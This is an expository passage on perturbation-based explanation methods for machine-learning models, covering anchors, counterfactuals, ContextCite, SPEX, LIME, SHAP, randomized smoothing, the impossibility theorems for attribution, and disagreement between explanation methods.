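For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the rule that "not" and "bad" are both present. When a computer replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones, the model still predicts a positive review at least 95 per cent of the time, the threshold set by τ = 0.95. If either word is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

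To find an anchor, the computer starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that makes the model's answer most stable. It stops once it has enough evidence that the answer stays the same in at least 95 per cent of the altered copies that fit the rule. Among rules that qualify, the investigator prefers one with high coverage, meaning it applies to a large share of all the altered copies.

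Anchors resemble the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied, but allow a few exceptions. The 95 per cent is measured on the altered copies, not on the inputs the model will receive in use. Altered copies of photographs can be very strange. To test an anchor for "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and laid unrelated pictures over the rest, producing beagles under water and beagles with human bodies.

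A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input x that would alter the model's answer. It is the input x′ that minimises the distance D(x, x′) among all inputs for which the model gives the desired answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses such explanations as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them or get a different result in future.

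Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 4 on the toy function, and an applicant at (1, 2) scores 3. The applicant could reach 4 by raising x₁ alone by about 0.24 or x₂ alone by 1. The nearest approved input by straight-line distance is about 0.22 higher in x₁ and about 0.06 higher in x₂.

What the applicant can change determines which of these explanations is most useful. If x₁ is age, only the change to x₂ helps. The investigator can build this constraint into the measure of distance, so the choice of distance again partly determines the answer. A counterfactual also identifies only one point on the other side of the boundary and does not show what the model does at other nearby inputs.

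### Deleting parts of a prompt

The same idea works for language models if the investigator treats parts of the prompt as the features. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find out which sentences in a supplied document led a model to make a particular statement. Their method is close to LIME:

1. Give the model a document and a question, and keep its answer.
2. Make new versions of the document by deleting a random selection of sentences.
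3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would give exactly the original answer. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this number from which sentences remain, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

Each sentence's weight in the surrogate is its score. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with a 98-sentence document, and 32 shortened versions were enough to fit a good surrogate. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. Because an answer often depends on only a handful of sentences, using the penalty reduces the number of runs needed.

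Deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs, plus one on the full document. It can also miss two sentences that duplicate each other, just as switching off a network's components one at a time can miss duplicate components. Random deletions sometimes remove both sentences, and if the answer changes only when both are gone, the fitted sum gives each half the credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete each sentence with probability one half, so a typical version of the Antarctica document is missing about 49 sentences. They don't give extra weight to nearly complete versions. Like SHAP, the method is local because it concerns one prompt and one answer, even though most of the altered prompts differ greatly from the original.

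The scores show which sentences caused the answer, whether or not those sentences support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, that sentence should get a high score. Someone looking for a citation wants a sentence that supports the claim, and the method may not provide one.

Other researchers have looked for ways to get similar scores with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up deleting one source at a time, for example by first using a substitute model to discard unpromising sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) again uses a simple proxy for the effects of deletion, this time using the model's attention.

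### Words that matter only together

A method that gives every word one score has difficulty with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model's scores for it, with higher numbers more positive, are as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Words left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 3 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| neither | 1 |

Adding "fails" raises the score by 4 if "never" is present and lowers it by 3 if it isn't. The average effect is +0.5, so a weighted sum would give "fails" a small positive weight. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard methods treat both words as positive in this sentence. To capture how the effect of one word depends on the other, a surrogate needs a separate term for the pair.

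Adding such terms soon requires a lot of computation. Earlier methods tested every possible group and could handle prompts of only about 20 parts. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few groups matter much, a pattern Kang and colleagues say is common in language models.

One method expresses the model's output for any set of deletions as a sum with one coefficient for each group of parts. A group's coefficient is added if an even number of its members remain in the prompt and subtracted if an odd number do. The method uses deletions designed so that the results separate into many small totals, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Running the model again with altered deletions flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which parts belong to the group. A decoding method from telecommunications, designed to recover messages sent over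 noisy lines, then identifies the group from the pattern.

The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the prompt, so a prompt with 1,000 parts takes about one and a half times as many runs as one with 100. On long inputs, the resulting surrogates predicted the effects of random deletions up to 20 per cent better than surrogates with one score per part.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on an altered version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

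That combination is typical of the original puzzle, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the familiar version too well. The guess is plausible, and the SHAP scores would not have prompted it, but the deletions alone don't confirm it. Changing the story while keeping its logic would test it more directly.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for a prompt with 100 parts, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to about a tenth by also using the fact that when a group of parts matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. When they removed one member from each of the strongest interactions in a set of examples, more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups that remained were also among the strongest.

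Decision trees are good at finding interactions like this because they add one condition at a time. Butler and colleagues therefore delete random parts of the prompt, train a collection of trees to predict the model's output from what remains, and extract the interactions from the trees. The resulting surrogates were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than surrogates that give each part a single score.

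Both methods depend on the model having the structure they assume. SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once. ProxySPEX would probably do poorly on a model whose output depended only on whether an odd number of three particular words were present, because no single word or pair would have any average effect on which the trees could split.

Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 coefficients to describe how a model responds to deletions from one input, even for film reviews of 256 words or more. That list is far shorter than a table of every possible deletion, but it may still be too much for a person to understand, since people can handle only a few interacting variables at once. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

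## What local perturbation can establish

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can prove that it depends on one part of the input by changing only that part and getting a different output. Language models often choose words partly at random, so the investigator has to compare output probabilities, as ContextCite does, or repeat each run often enough to rule out chance.

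An unchanged output proves much less than a changed one. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) pairs of cases differ only in input 17. One pair with different outputs proves that the model uses input 17, but proving that it never does would require checking every pair. If an investigator tested the decision tree that lowers a credit score once debt passes $10,000 only by adding $500 to a debt of $9,000, the score would stay the same, and the investigator might conclude that debt doesn't matter.

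If 3,000 randomly drawn pairs all show no change, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident that the input makes a difference in fewer than about one pair in 1,000. This holds only for pairs drawn in the same way, and the cases the model is used on may differ.

Even when the output changes, the reason can be unclear. If greying out part of a photograph changes a model's answer, the model may have been responding to an object there, to the object's colour, or to how bright that part of the picture was.

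### Finding a shortcut

A model can do well on a test by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that won't hold in use. To find out whether explanations help people notice shortcuts, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

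Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photos as wolves or huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a wolf photographed without snow for a husky and a husky photographed in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered again.

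| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. But the number who missed it fell from 15 to two, which is probably too large a drop for a second look alone to explain. The explanations only pointed the students to the snow, while the 60 further photographs showed what the classifier was doing, including that a light background could take the place of snow.

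Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a shortcut that nobody planted. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

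This classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time on a new test made from web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 69.0 per cent on the web pages but did worse than the first on the original test, at 88.6 per cent, so anyone choosing by the original test would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, improved the worse classifier by reading explanations and marking words to remove. Each round took them less than four minutes on average.

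More recently, in 2025, SPEX traced a trolley-problem error to a group of words, though the explanation for the error was only a guess.

People recognised these shortcuts because they already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. Often nobody has such knowledge. In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, Yilun Zhou, then a graduate student at MIT, gave the example of a model that diagnoses cancer better than doctors. The model might be faulty, or it might have picked up an early sign of disease that doctors don't know about or consider irrelevant.

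Explaining a model's predictions can't establish what causes the outcome in the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that researchers judge a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, and judge an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes themselves. A faithful explanation of Lipton's pneumonia model would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would be wrong. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, if existing theory or other evidence supports the hypothesis or if scientists can test it.

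### Guarantees for linear models and small changes

If a model and its surrogate are both weighted sums of the same inputs, fitting the surrogate to enough altered copies of a case recovers every coefficient exactly. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that the usual version of LIME for tables works somewhat differently. This version divides the range of each input into four parts, each holding a quarter of the training data, and records only whether an altered copy falls in the same part as the original case. Each coefficient therefore measures the difference between the average output for copies in that part and the average for copies outside it.

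Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, these coefficients are on average proportional to the true ones, but the constant of proportionality differs from input to input. They tested this on a model with ten inputs that used only two of them:

f = 10x₁ − 10x₂

LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 for the two inputs the model used and, apart from sampling noise, zero for the eight it didn't. It identified the right inputs but made the first look nearly three times as important as the second. With enough altered copies, repeated runs agree closely, so they reproduce this distortion as reliably as the correct part of the result.

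The constant can even be negative. Suppose a model outputs 10x, realistic values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and every altered copy has the same weight.

| Quarter containing the case | Average output there | Average output elsewhere | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| 1 to 2 | 15 | 21.7 | −6.7 |
| 2 to 3 | 25 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| 3 to 4 | 35 | 15 | 20 |

The slope is 10 everywhere, yet the coefficient is negative for half the cases. A negative coefficient correctly indicates that low values of x go with low outputs, but someone who read it as the effect of raising x would get the direction wrong.

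If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero and the input disappears from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg made x₂ disappear in their ten-input model by changing the neighbourhood width from 1 to 0.53, although x₂ mattered exactly as much as x₁. In their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they analyse the default settings, confirm the result for linear models, and warn of misleading artefacts when a model divides its inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

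A gradient comes with a simpler guarantee. If the output's rate of change with respect to an input is positive, a small enough increase in that input raises the output, and a small enough decrease lowers it. The gradient doesn't reveal how small is small enough. For the function x₁² + x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the rate for x₁ is 4. Lowering x₁ by h changes the output by

−4h + h²

so the output falls for any step shorter than 4 and rises for longer ones. That limit comes from the h² term, which an investigator with only the gradient wouldn't know about.

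In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) name linear models and infinitesimally small changes as special settings in which attribution methods can be reliable. In other settings, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, someone who wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis can vary the watermark and record the diagnoses, which answers the question directly for every version tried.

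### A radius within which the answer cannot change

However many nearby inputs an investigator tries, the model might behave differently at one they missed. This is a practical problem for image classifiers, because an attacker can usually find a change too small for a person to see that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to rule out such changes within a certain distance, by building a new classifier out of the old one:

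1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier, which they call the base classifier, on each copy.
3. Answer with the class that comes up most often.

They call the whole procedure the smoothed classifier. If its most common class has probability p_A among the noisy copies and the runner-up has probability p_B, its answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

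R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this gives

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change 100 of them by 0.11 each and the smoothed classifier's answer would provably stay the same.

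The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the 1 per cent of copies classified differently all lie in the direction the image moves. In that case, after a shift of length s, the original class would keep a share Φ(2.326 − s/0.5) of the copies, where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability.

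| Length of shift | Smallest possible share for the original class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

The original class keeps its majority up to a distance of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer shift, some base classifier consistent with them changes the answer.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier might still give a wrong answer for one particular image very close to the original. This would barely affect the smoothed classifier, because noisy copies would almost never land exactly on that image. An organisation that calculates a radius this way and then uses the base classifier therefore has no guarantee. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception, because smoothing doesn't change their answers.

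Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to compute a high-confidence lower bound on p_A. For each image, the chance of reporting too large a radius was at most 0.1 per cent. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, this method can't certify a radius beyond about 4σ.

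They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier labelled 67 per cent of images correctly, and for 49 per cent of images it was both correct and provably stable. For a radius of 2, those figures fell to 57 and 19 per cent. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

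### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who has learned how a model behaves should be better at predicting its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The test used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or not and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

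In one test, students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The network was wrong about half of the cases in this test, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer. In the other test, students saw a case and the network's output, and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

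Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods of their own. "Prototype" justified an answer by showing a similar known case, "decision boundary" showed edits that would reverse the answer, and "composite" combined the other four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins. The last two columns split the same responses by type of test.

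| Method | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | **+11.3 (±8.8)** | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) | −2.6 (±9.6) | **+9.5 (±8.6)** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| Composite | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

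Only the two results in bold are clearly above zero. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass this test by chance even if no explanation helped. The prototype method is a separate neural network that produces its own explanations, so only the LIME result shows local perturbation helping people predict another model. LIME substantially raised their accuracy on the income records, from a starting point of about 71 per cent. The margins of error are wide enough that other methods may also have helped.

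In one of the failures, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network classified it as negative. The anchor was "bittersweet", so the rule made no prediction once that word was gone. LIME gave each of its five words a tiny weight, so nothing suggested that changing three of them would reverse the answer. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the reversal.

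Students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably show how useful they were. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This matters because, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads a machine learning group at MIT, told MIT News, explanations make both experts and non-experts overconfident in a system's advice.

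*ALMANACS* (2023) proposes a similar test for language models, using yes-or-no questions. Its training and test questions come from different distributions, because otherwise someone could do well by interpolating between answers they had already seen. It also warns that if a model is usually right, an "explanation" can help people predict its answers without containing any information about how the model works.

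### Approximate explanations and partial understanding

Rudin objects to such explanations in principle, because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model about 95 per cent of 100,000 applicants. If the lender uses the surrogate to explain its decisions, 5,000 people will get an explanation that doesn't even match the decision they received.

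The lender can find those 5,000 people by running both models, but it's harder to find cases where the surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason. If inputs A and B always match in the lender's records, a surrogate fitted to those records could rely on B when the model relies on A, and the two would agree on every record. Changing B alone would expose the mistake, which is a good reason to prefer altered copies to existing records. Rudin's objection also has some formal support. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports proofs that, for most non-trivial models, no computer can feasibly generate explanations that are both interpretable and fully faithful.

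The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that scientists gain understanding from false models all the time. Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) compares LIME to an idealized scientific model, which deliberately misrepresents its subject to make it easier to understand. San Pedro's simplified pendulum equation, for example, is strictly false but easy to solve. In a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher says that LIME's simple formulas leave out features that make little causal difference and highlight the patterns that matter, which helps laypeople affected by a decision.

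In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Páez argues that what AI researchers call explanations differ too much from scientific explanations for our understanding of a model to depend on them. He thinks simple approximations can instead give people objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected. This comes in degrees, and a person can have some of it without a full explanation. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares rule lists and small decision trees with the toy models scientists use, but notes that a scientist's toy model represents something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model.

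Fleisher and Páez are right that an explanation can be false in places and still useful, but that doesn't show any particular method is a good idealization. *SIDEs* (2024) also accepts idealizations and sets out a way to check whether a method's distortions serve their purpose. It finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations fall short, though it suggests remedies.

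A physicist who uses the simplified pendulum equation can work out its error for any swing. Someone using LIME can measure the surrogate's average error on altered copies of an input, but a low average doesn't show which nearby inputs the surrogate gets wrong. If Fleisher's account is right, people who have seen LIME's explanations should also be better at predicting a model's outputs. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, they were better with income records, but any benefit with film reviews was too small to detect.

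## When a local explanation misdescribes its own neighbourhood

An explanation of one input can be misleading about other inputs almost identical to it. This is easiest to see with scores measured from a baseline, because they compare the input with another that may be very different from it.

Suppose a model predicts a field's crop yield from the amount of water x it receives, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the pump can deliver:

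f(x) = 1 − (x − 0.5)²

The yield peaks at x = 0.5. A field at 0.8 already gets too much water, and the slope there is −0.6, so a little more would lower the predicted yield. But if the baseline is a field with no water, the score for water is

f(0.8) − f(0) = 0.91 − 0.75 = +0.16

When a model has only one input, SHAP and integrated gradients must both produce this score, because their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. The score is correct as a comparison with a dry field, but a farmer who took it as advice to water more would make things worse.

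At x = 1 the predicted yield is 0.75, the same as at the baseline, so the score is 0. That score suggests that water makes no difference, but the slope is −1, so slightly less water would raise the predicted yield. A baseline of 0.5 would give the field at 0.8 a score of −0.09, which has the right sign, but choosing that baseline requires already knowing where the peak is.

### A theorem about baseline scores

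Bilodeau and colleagues, whose work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in its published form in 2024, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline.
- It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

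Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties.

Imagine someone who sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as one input increases slightly. Let a be the chance that they recognise a rising model as rising, and b the chance that they recognise a falling model as falling, each measured on the model that is hardest for them. Then

a + b ≤ 1

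Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0. Both total 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the case, such as responding to an input and ignoring it.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline at least sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood, as a black image or a set of training examples normally does. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to include models that behave in either way near the case and follow a few straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

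The proof works by changing the model's shape away from the case. Take three models that all output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and at the case, x = 1. One dips between these points and is rising at x = 1, another peaks between them and is falling at x = 1, and the third is flat. The input's score is 0 in all three, so the models can't be told apart by the score. With the right bends away from the case, a model can have any chosen score, whatever its behaviour near the case. The models in the proof are additive, so the result doesn't depend on interactions between inputs.

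Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trial eligibility as a real example of the inference that the theorem undermines. In that study, Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on their measure of survival. They may be right, but the scores alone don't establish it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which an input that matters scores exactly zero. In one, the first input's value is enough to determine the prediction, within a chosen tolerance, but that input scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

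The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient depends only on how the model behaves right at the case. Altering the model elsewhere does not affect the gradient, so it does reveal whether the output responds to small enough changes in an input.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Defenders of these methods can reply that the theorem is about worst cases. Any way of interpreting the scores will give wrong conclusions for some model, but this might rarely happen with ordinary models.

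Limiting the kind of model also helps, even if the model isn't linear. Suppose a bank uses only models that respond to each input in one direction, always up or always down. If an applicant has more debt than a single baseline applicant, and debt gets a negative score, then more debt never raises that model's output. Limiting how fast the output can change is not enough, because the theorem still holds under that limit.

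SHAP satisfies both of the conditions above, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. The theorem shows that we can't infer the model's behaviour near the case from a score. A better defence of SHAP is that it was designed to divide up a difference from a baseline, not to predict the effect of small changes.

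To see whether ordinary models cause trouble, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages. One of their simplest families of models is

f(x) = ax² − x

where a is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the case is x = 1 and the baseline is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half. The slope is then 2a − 1, but the score is 0.36a − 1. Whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, the slope is positive and the score negative. This happens for about 31 per cent of the models.

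They then tested networks trained in the ordinary way on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points, and they used 20 test cases to ask two questions about individual inputs:

- *Recourse*: does raising the input give a higher output than lowering it? They found the true answer by trying 20 values of the input, up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction.
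- *Spurious features*: does the output depend noticeably on this input? They answered yes if moving the input made the output vary more than it did in 80 per cent of comparison cases.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. For integrated gradients, setting every baseline input to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to its average, but nobody could have known that in advance. The gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the case, depend only on the model's behaviour near the case. These three methods did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

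Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a slope to describe them well. The image results are weaker evidence about everyday use because they treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas people usually apply LIME to patches of pixels and rarely want to know what a single pixel does.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many direct queries to the model it takes to answer a precise question. Suppose someone wants to know whether raising the value of each pixel in an X-ray's watermark by up to 0.05 can raise a diagnostic score by 0.01. Suppose also that the score never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel.

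If changing a single pixel raises the score by 0.01 at some point in that range, the score must stay above its original value for nearly 0.01 on either side. Unless the high point is near the edge, that stretch covers 40 per cent of the range, so five random trials have a 92 per cent chance of landing in it at least once. A higher score proves that the model responds to the pixel, so there are no false alarms.

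With ten pixels, the share falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and reaching a 90 per cent chance of success takes about 22,000 runs. With twenty pixels, it would take more than 200 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing the runs does much better unless someone knows more about the model. The method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, which may be hard to establish for a trained network.

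### Why random changes miss the worst one

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high gives a model 150,528 inputs, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Suppose the model adds them up, and each input changes by 0.001. If they all increase, the output rises by about 150. If each increases or decreases at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the output typically moves by about 0.39.

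Both changes have the same length, but the random one moves the output about 388 times less. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, 150,528, and holds for any linear model with that many. More trials hardly help, because the best of a million random changes would usually have a little over 1 per cent of the effect of the worst change. An investigator could try thousands of altered copies, see the output barely move, and wrongly conclude that nothing nearby would change it much.

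This helps explain why attackers can fool image classifiers with changes too small to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs and reported that these inputs often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because neural networks behave too much like linear models, whereas many people had first blamed the networks' nonlinearity. In a linear model, a huge number of tiny changes can all push the output the same way, as they do in the sum above.

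*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than changes chosen to fool them, by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this result to classifiers whose boundaries between answers curve only gently, and reported that it also held well for deep networks in their experiments. They also considered a search limited to m randomly chosen directions. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in any direction. With about 150,000 inputs, searching 1 per cent of the directions reduces the factor from 388 to 10, and a change 10 times as long as the shortest might still be too small to see.

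LIME tests very few of the ways a photograph can change, because it makes all its altered copies by greying out patches. Its surrogate can fit those copies closely without showing that a faint change spread over every pixel would reverse the model's answer. The gradient is better at revealing such a change, because it gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, at least for very small steps.

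### Altered copies unlike anything real

Changing one input at a time can also produce cases that never occur. Suppose a room has two thermometers whose readings, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. One model outputs x₁, and another outputs 10x₂ − 9x₁. The models agree on every pair of readings the thermometers can produce, but the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 for the first model and −9 and 10 for the second.

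Both sets of slopes correctly describe the effect of changing one thermometer alone. But one thermometer never changes alone, and the second model's output rises by one for every degree of warming. Someone who saw only the −9 might expect the output to fall.

Complicated models can behave much more strangely on unrealistic copies of an input, because their training didn't include any. Sarpong and Commey list such copies among the common reasons that attribution methods fail. Drawing only realistic copies avoids this problem, but the investigator then has to estimate how all the features depend on one another, and the scores may attribute influence to features that the model never uses.

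Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, describe a related problem with LIME. If the readable features LIME uses differ from the model's own inputs, two cases can be close in the readable features and far apart in the inputs. The surrogate may then fit neighbours that are not close to the case in the model's inputs. Maratea and Ferone also argue that explanations are least reliable where data are sparse and near the boundary between two answers, which is where people are likely to want them most. Their argument is general, and they report no measurements.

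### Different answers from the same method

Kopper's simulations showed that changing LIME's neighbourhood width can reverse the sign of an explanation, even with only two inputs. A good width gets harder to find as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an investigator makes 5,000 altered copies of a case by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every input, then weights them as LIME does, with a width of 0.5. A copy identical to the case would have a weight of 1.

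The weights of the 5,000 copies add up to about 556 with two inputs, so many copies influence the explanation. With ten inputs, the total falls below 0.1, so a second run can give a different explanation. When there are many inputs, the smallest width that gives stable answers may be much too wide to describe how the model behaves near the case.

Maratea and Ferone expect people to lose trust in a method that gives completely different explanations for two nearly identical inputs. But sometimes the model really does behave differently for the two inputs. With the decision tree that cuts credit scores at $10,000 of debt, an extra $100 changes the score of someone who owes $9,950 but not of someone who owes $10,050. One way to check whether the model or the sampling caused the difference is to repeat the explanation with new random copies.

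SHAP scores can be unstable as well. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that SHAP may meet several conditions for stability, but only under restrictive assumptions, including that the model is smooth. Decision trees violate this assumption because their outputs jump. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines models that detect floods in radar images and shows that the investigator's settings for altering the images can change the explanation even when the method and model stay the same.

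### When methods disagree

People who explain models often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it weighing against denial.

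Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.

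On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

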